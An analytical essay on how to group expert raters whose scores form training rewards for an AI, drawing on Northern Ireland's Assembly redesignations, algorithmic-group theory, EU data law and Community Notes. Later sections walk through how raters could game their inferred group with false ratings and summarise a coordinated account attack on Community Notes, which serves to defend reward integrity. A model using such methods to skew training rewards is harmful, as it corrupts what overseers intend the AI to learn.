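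Some studies are more favourable to demographic traits. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with separate components that can specialise in different demographic groups. It did especially well on three datasets with high disagreement, and poorly on one where traits had little connection with ratings. However, the model was also given each rater's identity, and on four of the five datasets the overlap between raters in training and testing was at least 85%. Its strongest result came from the fifth, where the overlap was only 40%. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) also reports that rich combinations of traits explain a substantial amount where single traits did not. Rich combinations are also the most likely to single out an individual, so this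 result does not settle whether the model learned about groups.

The nearest evidence on experts judging research comes from peer review. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) examined 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE*, which tells reviewers to judge only whether the science is valid. On a scale from 1 to 4, reviewers gave about 0.11 points more for each step closer they were to the authors in the co-authorship network. Favouritism towards friends can't easily explain all of this, because co-authors of an author's co-authors were more generous than reviewers further away, although neither group had much to gain. Teplitskiy and colleagues think that people close in the network tend to share a school of thought.

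They inferred those schools from co-authorship rather than asking reviewers to declare one. The effect is also small, about 4% of the scale per step, and the reviewers barely agreed with one another. The two schools in the twelve-rater example differ by 75% of the scale on P, so real schools may be much harder to tell apart than those in the example. On the other hand, *PLOS ONE* reviewers were not supposed to consider importance, which is one of the things alignment researchers disagree about most.

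Experts may also misjudge how partisan they are. In an experiment with 2,425 economists in 19 countries, researchers randomly varied the named source of a statement. According to Evonomics, an economics website, respondents agreed less with the same statement when it appeared to come from outside the mainstream, and their self-reported political orientation strongly influenced this bias. Yet 82% said that one should consider only a statement's content. A rater who declines to name a school may likewise be mistaken in sincerely believing that they judge every proposal on its merits.

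### The Northern Ireland Assembly

The Northern Ireland Assembly has relied on declared groups in much harder conditions than a research panel is likely to face. The 1998 Belfast Agreement created it to share power between unionists, who want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. Political theorists disagree about whether to fix such groups in advance or let people choose them. The Assembly lets each member choose to be designated Unionist, Nationalist or Other, but the first two designations carry extra power. In 2001, candidates for First Minister and Deputy First Minister stood as a pair and needed a majority of everyone voting, a majority of the unionists and a majority of the nationalists. The vote of an Other counted only towards the overall majority.

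That autumn David Trimble, leader of the Ulster Unionist Party, wanted to return as First Minister. Nationalists unanimously supported him and his proposed deputy, but unionists were almost evenly divided. Under the Assembly's rules, a member's change of designation took effect after 30 days, and the member then had to keep it until the next election. On 2 November, a day before the legal deadline for electing a First Minister, the small Women's Coalition proposed that changes take effect at once. The official record of the Northern Ireland Assembly (2001) shows that Jane Morrice, one of the party's two members, told colleagues that neither of them had been persuaded to change identity. She said the party drew support from unionists, nationalists and others, and wanted its votes to count. The Assembly passed the motion, and the Speaker read out two letters redesignating Morrice as a Unionist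 and Monica McWilliams as a Nationalist.

Trimble still lost. Over 70% of the members voting supported him, but only 29 of the 59 unionists did. Attention turned to the Alliance Party, which rejected the division of society into two camps. Its leader, David Ford, had called the change of rules a charade and said his party would take no part. Cadwallader reported in the *Irish Echo* that Alliance gave way late on Saturday in return for a promised review of the voting procedures. When the Northern Ireland Assembly debated another rule change on Monday, an opponent read Ford's words back to him. On Tuesday the Assembly approved the new rule, which allowed members to change designation at once and again after seven days. Three Alliance members, including Ford, changed their designation to Unionist by letter, and Trimble won.

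| Vote in November 2001 | All members in favour | Unionists in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 November, first rule change | 65 of 95 | 26 of 56 (46.4%) | Passed |
| 2 November, election | 72 of 102 | 29 of 59 (49.2%) | Failed |
| 6 November, second rule change | 70 of 99 | 28 of 57 (49.1%) | Passed |
| 6 November, election | 70 of 99 | 31 of 60 (51.7%) | Passed |

The same 99 people voted the same way in both votes on 6 November, and only three labels changed in between. Trimble needed at least two changes, because one would have left him with exactly half of the unionists. In the twelve-rater example, changing a label also reverses the result without anyone changing a score.

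Changing the rule about labels was also easier than winning the election that the labels protected. A rule change could pass with the support of 60% of the members voting, including at least 40% of the unionists and 40% of the nationalists. Most of the unionists voting opposed both changes but could not stop them. If an operator promises the schools an equal say but can redefine them without a majority in each, a school could likewise be redefined against the wishes of most of its members.

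Critics said that the manoeuvre destroyed the safeguard. Peter Robinson of the Democratic Unionist Party argued that the double majority was meant to ensure that both communities really supported a decision. Another unionist, Peter Weir, warned that 28 unionists could pose as nationalists for a single vote. McWilliams answered that people should be free to define themselves. That freedom is much of the appeal of declaration, but here it let members join a group in order to outvote most of its existing members. Ford argued more convincingly that the rules made the votes of Others count for less. Such a rule gives people a reason to change their label even if their beliefs haven't changed.

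Robinson proposed requiring a majority of a designation's existing members to approve each newcomer. The Assembly rejected this by 70 votes to 29. The rule would probably have blocked the three Alliance members, but it would also have let established members decide who counts as one of them. On the twelve-rater panel, three of the four ambitious researchers could use such a rule to exclude someone who sincerely shares their aims but likes P.

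The UK Parliament later passed a different restriction, which lets party members change designation only if they join another party or leave their own, and independents only if they join one. Under that law, Ford and his two colleagues would have had to leave Alliance, and Morrice the Women's Coalition. The law makes switching harder without requiring anyone to judge sincerity, although members can still choose their first designation tactically. A panel could require a rater who changes school to publish their new research priorities. Tying the label to an employer would work badly, since Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its direction without its members having to change jobs.

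### Would a panel have voters and a press?

Openness let everyone see who was responsible for the manoeuvre in Belfast, though it did not prevent it. The official record lists each vote by name and designation. The Irish Times' *Alliance will help Trimble election today* reported in advance that at least three Alliance members would redesignate, and that Trimble should have 31 unionist votes against a possible 30. Opponents went to the High Court. In the United States, PBS NewsHour's *Northern Ireland Assembly Elects Leaders* (2001) reported the "last second maneuver" the next day.

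Unlike the Assembly, a research panel has no voters. Assembly members expected an election by May 2003, and Robinson accused the Women's Coalition of planning to become Others again before facing it. For a rater, the nearest equivalent to voters is the rest of the school, including researchers who are not on the panel. They could withdraw their support from a rater who represents them badly, but only if the school is organised enough to do so and the operator agrees to replace the rater. Employers and funders already have power over raters, but they would make poor substitutes for voters because some of them will have a stake in the AI that the reward trains.

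The press has a closer equivalent, because alignment researchers argue in public. Some would surely write about a suspicious change of label if they could see it, but usually they could not. Baig and colleagues identified their raters only by number, which protects people from pressure over individual scores. Publishing each school's average could expose those scores in very small schools. In a school of one, the average is that person's score, and in a school of two, each member can work out the other's.

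An operator could instead publish each label change with its date and the rewards before and after it. Outsiders would see that a single label change had moved P ahead of Q, and could ask the operator and both schools to explain it. The operator would not need to name the rater, though colleagues on a panel of twelve might guess who it was.

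## Can a rater contest an inferred group?

A rater who declares a new school chooses the change, but an inferred group can change without anyone choosing it. After the rater scores a few more proposals, the operator may rerun the algorithm and find that it places the rater in a different group. The operator need not tell them. If they found out and disagreed, it isn't obvious whom they would contact or what they could ask for.

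### Groups that nobody joined

In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, the Oxford legal scholar Sandra Wachter (2022) calls such groups algorithmic groups. Some have everyday names, such as dog owners or video gamers, but others don't, such as people who scroll through a web page at a certain speed. The groups may exist only briefly, members often don't know they belong, and some groups are based on false inferences. Algorithmic groups seldom correspond to sex, ethnicity or the other traits that anti-discrimination law protects.

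The last point matters because a claimant in Europe normally has to link the harm to one of those traits. Wachter describes cases in which the EU's Court of Justice refused to treat obesity or chronic illness as protected in its own right, or to combine age and sexual orientation into a new category. Four researchers who all dislike deception detectors would therefore have little chance of winning such a claim.

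Wachter's proposed remedy starts from the law's existing suspicion of decisions that turn on things people can't change, such as their age. She argues that an algorithmic group can be just as hard to leave, and calls this artificial immutability. It has five sources:

- Opacity: people lack information about the data or the criteria.
- Vagueness: they know that something counts, such as their online behaviour, but not how much or in which direction.
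- Instability: the criteria shift as the system learns.
- Involuntariness and invisibility: the system records things people do without meaning to, such as moving their eyes.
- Lack of a social concept: no word exists for the group, so members can't recognise themselves in it.

In the interview *How can we protect members of algorithmic groups from AI-generated unfair outcomes?* (Wachter and Sutcliffe, 2022), Wachter says that anyone who uses a group outside a person's control, in a decision that could damage that person's life chances, should have to justify it, though she doesn't want to ban grouping. She also thinks transparency is not enough by itself, because applicants who learn that a camera is tracking their eyes still can't do much about how their eyes move.

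### How well does the theory fit expert raters?

Wachter was thinking of loan and job applicants facing a company that holds all the information. A dozen alignment researchers are better placed, because they know they are on a panel and most of them could follow the algorithm's arithmetic. If they don't know how it grouped them, that is because the operator hasn't told them, so opacity and vagueness are fairly easy to fix. Involuntariness applies only in part, since raters choose each score but don't intend the pattern across fifty scores that groups them with three particular colleagues.

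Instability is worse on a small panel. An inferred position is relative to everyone else's, so when one colleague leaves, the algorithm may move a rater who changed nothing. Community Notes has so many raters that one departure hardly matters. Whether an inferred group lacks a social concept depends on what the algorithm finds. The division between pragmatists and the ambitious school already has a name, but if the algorithm finds a division that blends views on interpretability with a taste for short proposals, a rater could not say whether it described them.

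Inferred groups do well on one of Wachter's tests, which requires a proven or at least intuitive link between a criterion and the decision. An employer who favours applicants for using a particular browser fails it. Past scores have an obvious link to future scores, and Sorensen and colleagues found that past scores generally predicted ratings better than declared traits did. But predicting a person's scores, however accurately, doesn't settle how much weight those scores deserve.

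The stakes are usually lower too. A rater put in the wrong group loses some influence over what an AI learns, but doesn't lose a loan or a job. The stakes rise if pay or a place on the panel depends on the grouping.

The theory fits raters badly on control, which Wachter values most. Control is mostly harmless for her applicants. If a university selects on grades, an applicant can study harder, and nobody minds. But raters can control their inferred group only through their scores, so to leave it, they have to give scores they don't believe. A panel that offered raters this kind of control would encourage strategic rating. Expert raters need a way to contest their placement with a person without changing their scores.

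### From notice to remedy

Raters can't contest their group unless they know which one they are in. Polis does fairly well here, because it can show participants the map of opinion groups while voting is still open. The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* acknowledges that this opens the method to criticism, since seeing results may affect how people form opinions. On a panel of twelve, a rater who saw that their closest colleagues were all in the other group might begin to score more like them. An operator could reduce this effect by telling each rater their group only after a round of scoring has closed. X doesn't show Community Notes contributors their positions, but it publishes the algorithm and the ratings, so a contributor who can program could work out their own.

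A rater also needs to know which of their scores put them in the group. Polis identifies the statements that most set a group apart, which explains the group but not why a given person is in it. Community Notes can't give a short list of these scores, because its model estimates every rater's position at once. The operator of a small panel could make one by leaving out one past score at a time, refitting the model, and noting when the rater changes group. With twelve raters, this would take very little computing. However, if the algorithm groups two raters because their scores are alike, a full explanation to one reveals the other's scores.

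A rater will also want to know what would have changed their group and the reward. The effect on the reward is easy to calculate in the twelve-rater example. Suppose the algorithm puts one rater in the wrong group because of their past scores, and the equal-school rule applies.

| The algorithm's mistake | P | Q | Higher reward | Misplaced rater's share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
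| None | 0.575 | 0.625 | Q | |
| One pragmatist placed with the four ambitious researchers | 0.650 | 0.600 | P | 10%, instead of 6.25% |
| One ambitious researcher placed with the eight pragmatists | 0.533 | 0.639 | Q | 5.6%, instead of 12.5% |

The misplaced ambitious researcher loses more than half of their influence and has good reason to complain, although Q wins anyway. The misplaced pragmatist has no reason to complain, because they gain influence and their preferred proposal wins. That second mistake harms the four ambitious researchers, all of whom the algorithm placed correctly. If raters could contest only their own placement, those four could not challenge the one mistake that changes the reward. Neither Community Notes nor Polis gives participants a calculation like this.

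A rater can contest an inferred group only if somebody has the power to change the placement. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a case in which four Uber drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after software flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown any meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to overturn the result.

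Those are good tests for a rating panel, and neither Community Notes nor Polis would pass them. A Polis organiser can remove a statement, which may shift everyone on the map, but has no procedure for moving one person. X leaves placement to the algorithm. This restraint has some merit, because anyone who can move a single label on the twelve-rater panel can choose between P and Q. Anyone reviewing labels on that panel should at least have to give written reasons, and ideally would not know which proposal a change would favour.

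Finally, a successful challenge should correct the reward as well as the label. This matters less for Polis, which recalculates as votes come in and produces a picture for people to discuss. A Community Notes verdict can also change when the algorithm reruns, though some readers will already have seen the note.

AI training is harder to correct, because once it has made proposals like P more likely, fixing the label changes later rewards but not what the AI has already learned. The operator could retrain the AI from a copy saved before the mistake, which may be expensive, or continue with corrected rewards and hope that they undo the effects of the earlier ones. A reward model that learned from the wrongly grouped scores would need retraining too. All of this requires a record of which grouping produced which rewards. It would be easier to tell raters their groups a week or two before using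 those groups in training, and to hear objections first.

### Three complaints that need different answers

A rater who says "I am in the wrong group" is making a factual claim about one person. The operator can check whether the rater's other scores fit a different group better, read what the rater has published, and ask for the rater's own account. If the complaint is right, the remedy is to move the rater, or to split their weight between two groups if they fit neither well.

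A rater who says "this group is not real" is contesting the division itself, so moving one person won't resolve the complaint. For example, an ambitious researcher could object to the earlier split of the eight pragmatists into five and three, which made P win, without disputing anybody's placement. To test the objection, the operator could redo the grouping without some past scores, or with other reasonable settings, and see whether the same split appears. It could also check whether the two groups score new proposals differently. The five and the three gave the same scores as each other on both P and Q, which is evidence against the split, though two proposals are a small sample. If a division fails such tests, the operator should merge the groups, and if every division fails, the pooled mean is the obvious fallback. The lack of a name is weaker evidence against a group, because researchers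 can share an outlook before anyone has named it.

Someone who objects to a group's weight may still accept the group and its membership. The eight pragmatists could agree that the other four form a real school and still ask why each of its members counts twice as much as each pragmatist. Only changing the aggregation rule, not rerunning the algorithm, would resolve this complaint, so it has to reach someone with authority over the rule.

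Assuring the eight pragmatists that the algorithm placed everyone correctly would not answer their question. An operator with a single appeals form will still be tempted to treat every complaint as the first kind, which is the easiest to check.

### The case for inferring groups anyway

An operator could avoid many of these difficulties by asking raters for their school, but there is still a strong case for inferring groups. One reason is that the reward is made of scores, and a researcher who calls themselves ambitious may score like a pragmatist for years. If the purpose of grouping is to balance ways of scoring, it makes sense to group raters by how they score.

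An inferred group also doesn't need a label, which people might choose to suit themselves. The three Alliance members in Belfast changed groups by writing a letter. A rater can't change their inferred group that way, but might be able to by giving false scores.

Inferring groups could help minorities without an organisation, such as scattered researchers whose school no form would list. With enough of their scores, an algorithm could group them, and the equal-school rule would then protect their view. Wachter worries about groups whose members don't know they belong, but these researchers might be glad to learn that they belong to one.

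Lastly, if the code and data are open, anyone can repeat the calculation, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did for Community Notes, but no one can check in this way whether a rater's declaration was sincere.

The argument from unorganised minorities is the most persuasive of these, but it depends on having many scores. If each proposal has as few scores as Baig and colleagues collected, an algorithm could easily mistake a few people's chance agreement for a school, or miss a real one. The argument from openness is weaker for a small panel than for Community Notes, because colleagues on a panel of twelve would probably recognise one another's tastes in the data even without names. The operator might therefore have to show the data to an independent auditor instead of publishing it.

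A rater who reruns the code and gets the same position learns that the operator followed the published procedure and didn't adjust the result by hand. But the rerun doesn't show which of their scores mattered or whether another reasonable setting would have put them on the other side, and a faulty method will produce the same error again. Open code and data let someone investigate these questions by leaving out scores or changing settings, but somebody still has to do that work and explain the results in words.

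### What European law gives a rater

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, drew a similar distinction in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet, and the customer wanted to know how the assessment worked. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, requires the company to describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Simply handing over an algorithm does not meet this requirement, but it may be appropriate to explain how far different data would have changed the result.

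This comes close to what a rater needs to contest a group. The ruling also says that if an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's protected data, the company must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. That could happen often on a small panel, since one rater's position makes little sense without the others' scores.

It is doubtful whether a rater could rely on the ruling, though. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) links the duty to explain to Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The grouping is probably automated enough to meet the first condition if nobody reviews the placements. The ruling also helps the rater a little on what counts as a decision, because the company that had to explain itself had only calculated the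 score, while another company refused the contract.

But the refusal directly affected the customer, whereas halving a rater's weight directly affects an AI's reward, and the rater may never notice. So Article 22 probably does not cover the weighting by itself. It could apply if the same calculation also decides who stays on the panel or gets paid. The 2022 version of Community Notes dropped raters who disagreed too often with provisional verdicts, and a similar filter on paid experts would look much more like Uber's deactivations. No court seems to have ruled on either situation.

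A rater could use the ordinary right of access, which doesn't depend on Article 22, to ask for their scores and the position an algorithm infers from them. The scores are personal data, and the inferred position very likely is too. Turki reports that six Uber drivers used this right to seek information about matching, pricing and ratings, and that drivers for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, brought a similar case. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose specified data and meaningful information about certain automated decisions. This is the nearest precedent for paid raters, although the drivers depended on the platforms for work, as most researchers on a panel would not.

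Raters can also object to the use of their data if the operator's legal basis is its own legitimate interests. The operator must then stop, unless it has compelling grounds to continue. This helps raters who want to leave the panel but does little for those who want to stay and be in a different group.

These rights may soon change, because the European Commission has proposed amendments in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, quotes a clause that would let organisations refuse or charge for a request if the person "exploits the rights conferred by the GDPR for purposes other than data protection". A rater who asked for their position in order to dispute a reward could expect that reply. Turki describes a European Trade Union Institute study that applied the proposed amendments to past cases and concluded that the drivers would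 have had a harder time. Under the Commission's version of Article 22, Uber could also have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contract with drivers even if a person could have made the decision. An early draft by the member states dropped the changes that would weaken Article 22, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

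The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reports that the position would make unfounded or excessive access requests easier to refuse, but would extend the right to object to all processing of personal data for AI, whatever the legal basis. That extension would benefit raters whose data an operator uses under a contract. Under another clause, pseudonymous data is not personal data for a third party who cannot identify the person. A developer that bought scores from a panel company under code numbers might therefore have no direct obligations to the raters, although it would struggle to show that it couldn't identify a dozen well-known experts. None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February, after which negotiations can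 begin.

Employment rules add little for now. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work provides for human oversight of algorithmic decisions, but such legislation mainly covers people who work through platforms like Uber (Euronews, 2025). EU lawmakers have since recommended that workers in general be able to request explanations and reviews. According to ITPro's *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of ‘algorithmic management’ systems*, this would apply to decisions "taken or supported" by algorithms, so workers would not have to argue over whether software decided alone.

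A panel that an American company recruits from American fellowships may fall outside EU law. Its raters could still ask for contracts that give them notice, an explanation and a reviewer. Experienced alignment researchers are hard to replace, so they have more bargaining power than Uber's drivers had, if they ask before scoring starts.

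## How can raters change the group they are assigned?

A rater who dislikes their inferred group can change it without waiting for a reviewer to move them. The algorithm computes each rater's position from their past ratings, so a rater can control that position by choosing ratings carefully. Strategic raters usually give false scores to influence the result for the item being scored, but they can also do so to change where the algorithm places them. On a small panel, this second use can be more effective.

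### Seven false ratings

Suppose that before rating P and Q, the twelve researchers scored twelve other proposals, and that for each one, everyone in one school approved and no one in the other did. The operator places each rater with the school they matched on most of the twelve. One of the eight pragmatists wants to get into the ambitious school's group to help P win. This rater needs to give seven false ratings, because six would leave them exactly halfway between the schools.

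The rater scores P and Q honestly when they arrive. Under the equal-school rule, changing groups raises the rater's share of the total weight from 1/16 to 1/10, as it did for the misplaced pragmatist, and P beats Q by 0.65 to 0.60.

Exaggerating would have worked less well than changing groups. If the same rater had stayed with the pragmatists and given P the maximum of 1 and Q a 0, Q would still have won, by 0.594 to 0.578. Two pragmatists would have to exaggerate together to put P ahead. Exaggerated scores also stand out, while an auditor who checked how the rater scored P and Q after changing groups would find nothing wrong, because those two scores are sincere and the false ones are all on older proposals that nobody is arguing about any more.

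### What the false ratings cost

The seven false ratings also entered the rewards for the earlier proposals, which could hurt the rater's own side. Suppose the twelve proposals came in six pairs like P and Q, with the same scores as P and Q. If the rater scores one of these pairs as an ambitious researcher would, the reward for the proposal like P falls by 0.047 and the reward for the proposal like Q rises by 0.016. The proposal like Q already had the higher reward in each pair, so this only widens its lead. When the AI has written just two answers, the size of the lead doesn't affect which one training favours.

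The false ratings hurt the rater if the earlier pairs were closer. A pair of false scores reverses any result where the pragmatists' favourite was ahead by less than 0.0625. Seven false ratings cover three pairs and half of a fourth, so the rater could lose as many as four narrow wins to gain one.

To stay in the new group, the rater also has to keep scoring falsely about half of the time. The honest scores for P and Q bring the rater's record to seven matches with each school, and one more honest score would send them back to the pragmatists. In this example, the later false scores don't hurt the rater. The seven remaining pragmatists still give their school's scores, all five members of the other group now give the ambitious school's, and the rewards come out at 0.575 and 0.625, just as they would if the rater had never moved. The rater can therefore score falsely on contests that don't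 matter to them and honestly on the ones that do, and each honest pair of scores shifts the result by 0.10 in their favour. This depends on all members of a school giving the same scores. In a real panel, scores within a school vary, so the later false scores would sometimes work against the rater.

### Shorter routes

A rater who agrees with the pragmatists about everything would need seven false ratings to be grouped with the ambitious school. Someone who sincerely sided with the ambitious school on four of the twelve proposals would need only three. If raters can choose what to score, as they can on Community Notes, this second rater could switch groups without any false ratings by skipping five of the eight proposals on which they agree with the pragmatists. Their record would then match the ambitious school on four proposals and the pragmatists on three.

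When raters are placed on a line, one may be able to change the result without crossing to the other side. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that the penalties in the Community Notes model pull a new rater's position towards zero, so the algorithm treats newcomers as neutral until they have rated enough notes. A neutral rater looks like the impartial judge whose opinion should count most. In the simplified line used earlier, with the schools at +1/2 and −1/2, moving one pragmatist to zero cuts Q's lead from 0.05 to 0.005, and moving them slightly past zero puts P ahead. A pragmatist who replaced a departing colleague just before the vote on P and Q would start near zero without having given any false ratings.

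Raters can also exploit the way the Community Notes model adjusts for leniency. The model subtracts a rater's usual generosity, so a high rating from a harsh rater raises a note's score more than the same rating from a generous one. Selvam and colleagues mention that attackers could build up a history of harsh ratings to gain this advantage. An operator would struggle to tell such a rater from an honest one. The cautious rater R1 in the study by Baig and colleagues would gain the same advantage just by being strict.

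Goyal and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose scores track the consensus on quality once viewpoint is taken into account. They acknowledge that an adversary could rate many notes honestly to build up influence, then use it against a few targets. This adversary gives false ratings last, on the items that matter, whereas a rater who wants to change groups gives them first.

### The attack on Community Notes

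Selvam and colleagues tested how far a coordinated group could take this on the Community Notes algorithm. Their imagined adversary controls several accounts and wants a particular note to reach the public. In phase one, the accounts rate other notes so that the algorithm spreads the accounts out along the line, as if they belonged to people with different views. In phase two, they all rate the target note Helpful. The algorithm counts this as agreement among people who usually disagree and raises the note's score, i_n.

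For phase one, the adversary needs to know how a person at a given position would rate each note. This can be calculated with the rating model if the note's own helpfulness and position are known, but X releases its ratings 48 hours late, so an adversary can't calculate those two values for a new note. Selvam and colleagues predicted them from the note's wording, using a small neural network they had trained on about 427,000 older notes. Each account then gave whichever of the three possible ratings was closest to the rating model's prediction for someone at its target position.

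The researchers added 100 simulated accounts to the ratings that X had released by January 2025. The accounts had target positions spaced evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, and each rated 100 randomly chosen notes. The algorithm, run on the enlarged dataset, gave the accounts positions from about −0.4 to 0.4. This was enough for phase two, which only requires accounts on both sides of zero.

Selvam and colleagues then measured how many added ratings would lift a note over the threshold of 0.40. They used notes less than two weeks old, because X locks the status of older ones. A program added ratings one at a time, choosing the position and rating that together raised i_n the most, and recalculated the note's numbers after each one. The table gives the share of notes that needed fewer than ten added ratings. Each row includes the notes in the rows above it.

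| Note's score before the attack | Positions limited to the range the accounts reached (−0.4 to 0.4) | Any position from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05, the threshold for Not Helpful status | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.13, the lowest quarter | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24, the median | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40, the threshold for display | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The 10.7% figure in the paper's abstract assumes that the adversary can place accounts anywhere on the line. Within the range that the simulated accounts actually reached, the figure is 7.0%. With so few ratings, the attack did not lift any of the worst notes above the threshold, and it worked best on notes that were already fairly close to it. The added positions did not need to be very precise. When the researchers shifted each one by a random amount of up to 0.15, 99% of cases needed at most one more rating. The same method can also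 push a displayed note below the threshold.

These results come from a simulation of only the core algorithm. X also runs other checks, so the percentages don't show how many notes an attacker could get published on the live site. Five of the seven authors have worked for the operator, one of them as an intern, so they have an interest in how secure the system looks. But they published a weakness in it, and outsiders can repeat the test with X's public code and ratings.

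The simulation also assumed that nobody except the attacker added ratings, but a real note attracts many more once it is displayed. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that raters with differing viewpoints pull down notes already on display. In its rerun of the algorithm without these raters, the notes that had disappeared scored substantially higher. The paper discusses two explanations, that these raters are catching poor notes or that they are working against good ones for ideological reasons. Under either explanation, an attacker on X would have to keep countering their ratings. A closed panel has no later raters, so if a relocated rater puts P ahead, nobody marks it down afterwards.

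### How a bad rating can raise a score

Selvam and colleagues also found that a Not Helpful rating can raise a note's score. This can happen because the algorithm fits a line to the note's ratings and takes the score, i_n, from the line's height at position zero.

Suppose five raters at position −0.5 all rate a note Helpful, and nobody else has rated it. The algorithm must estimate the line's height at zero from ratings that all lie to one side. With the penalties from 2022 and typical values for the other terms, the line slopes downwards to the right and i_n is 0.28. The fit attributes much of the support to the five raters' shared viewpoint.

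Now a sixth rater, at −1, rates the note. A Helpful rating raises i_n to 0.34, but a Not Helpful rating raises it to 0.58, well past the threshold. With the Not Helpful rating, the line has to be low at −1 and higher at −0.5, so it slopes upwards to the right and is higher still at zero. In effect, the algorithm predicts that raters in the centre, none of whom has seen the note, would like it even more than the first five did.

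This calculation scales the penalties to the number of ratings on the note, as Selvam and colleagues do in their derivation. X's live system uses a fixed penalty based on the average note, which weakens the effect on notes with few ratings. The effect also occurs only when the existing raters are clustered on one side and the new rater is further out on that side. In a summary for general readers, Selvam and colleagues say it happens "in unusual cases".

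This could not happen to P or Q, because raters from both schools scored them. But if an operator drew four raters at random from the panel of twelve for each proposal, all four would come from the same school about one time in seven. The rater furthest out could then raise a proposal's reward by marking it down. An operator who uses a fitted line can avoid this by having raters from both schools score every proposal.

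### From anonymous crowds to known experts

An attacker on Community Notes can add ratings by adding accounts. A panel has a fixed membership, so an attacker would have to get a fake expert onto it or use an existing member. Shah, Bok and colleagues (2025), in *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review*, report that staff at OpenReview, which runs peer review for most leading AI conferences, uncovered 94 fraudulent reviewer profiles. Researchers had signed up under other people's names and publication records to review their own papers. All 94 profiles had working email addresses, 92 of them at reputable universities.

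Those conferences recruit thousands of reviewers and can't talk to each of them. An operator who needs twelve raters can call them all, and raters who discuss proposals with one another would soon notice an impostor, so impersonation is a minor risk for a panel of this size.

Fake identities matter more where people can create them freely. Gitcoin, a funding platform for open-source projects, adds matching money to public donations. Gitcoin's *Leveling the Field* explains that projects get less of this money when their donors belong to the same tightly connected clusters. Gitcoin infers those clusters largely from past donations, so donors can raise a project's match by looking different from one another. In *Our Sybil Resistance Strategy for GG20*, Joel_m and umarkhaneth describe splitting the gifts of each project's ten biggest donors among up to 100 invented wallets each, in a round with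 about 4,000 real donors. Even 1,000 new wallets won a project at most an extra 0.2 percentage points of the funding, because the copies' donations were alike. The two warn that they did not try every strategy, and that no system can fully stop such attacks using donation data alone. Known experts can't create extra identities, but each can still try to look different from their natural allies.

They also need far fewer false ratings to change a result. Nine accounts that prepared as the simulated ones did would cast 900 ratings before rating their target. On the panel of 1,200 described earlier, the 45 people who had to change groups would need 315 false ratings in total. On the panel of twelve, one person casting seven false ratings is enough.

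Small numbers also make collusion easier. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ran the Community Notes algorithm on simulated ratings from 10,750 raters. When about 20% of them agreed to mark down good notes from one side, almost none of those notes passed, while the other side's notes were unaffected. As few as 5% could block 90% of the targeted notes, depending on how polarised the raters were and which notes they chose to rate. X filters out raters who often disagree with the verdicts, and this worked when there were few bad raters. But once about 12% of raters were marking down good notes of every kind, their ratings had shifted the verdicts, so the filter no longer detected them.

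These percentages don't transfer directly to a panel, where one person is 8% of the total, and the simulated raters could also recognise good notes more reliably than real ones could. The number of people involved is a more useful comparison. A fifth of Truong and colleagues' crowd is 2,150 people, who would be hard to recruit and harder to keep quiet. On the panel of twelve, two pragmatists could put P ahead by agreeing to exaggerate, without changing groups.

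Research on peer review suggests that such agreements are hard to spot. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) examined groups of reviewers who ask to be assigned one another's papers. In one dataset, colluders who escaped detection could get themselves assigned up to 30% of the papers written by other members of their ring. Detection is hard partly because colluders with shared expertise ask for papers they might honestly want to review, according to *CABAL* (2026), a simulation of similar rings. A defence that targets unusual closeness therefore risks penalising tightly connected research communities, such as a school of alignment researchers. Members of a school score alike because they agree, and an algorithm that infers groups from similar scores is designed to find that pattern.

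Outsiders can also pressure experts whose names are known. In November 2025, a software fault exposed the names of reviewers and authors for more than 10,000 submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference. The organisers found that some authors and reviewers had tried to collude, and that third parties had harassed reviewers or offered them bribes. They froze the discussions and restored every review to its state before the discussion period. A company that wanted an AI to favour its kind of research might need to win over only one rater on a panel of twelve.

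Experts also have the advantage of knowing the subject. Selvam and colleagues needed a neural network to predict which side would like a note, but an interpretability researcher can usually tell from the first paragraph whether a proposal belongs to the ambitious school. If the operator shows raters the scores that decided their group so that they can contest it, they also learn which scores to change. Given how little the raters in the study by Baig and colleagues agreed, though, knowing a proposal's school may not be enough to predict how colleagues will score it. If few proposals divide the schools cleanly, a rater can't be sure which false scores will move them to another group.

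Experts risk more if they are caught gaming their group assignment. Selvam and colleagues assume that attackers use disposable accounts and have no reputation to lose, but a researcher whose colleagues know who is on the panel does have one. Gaming would still be hard to prove. Researchers do change their minds, as Anthropic's interpretability team did, and seven scores that favour another school look the same whether the rater has changed their mind or is pretending.

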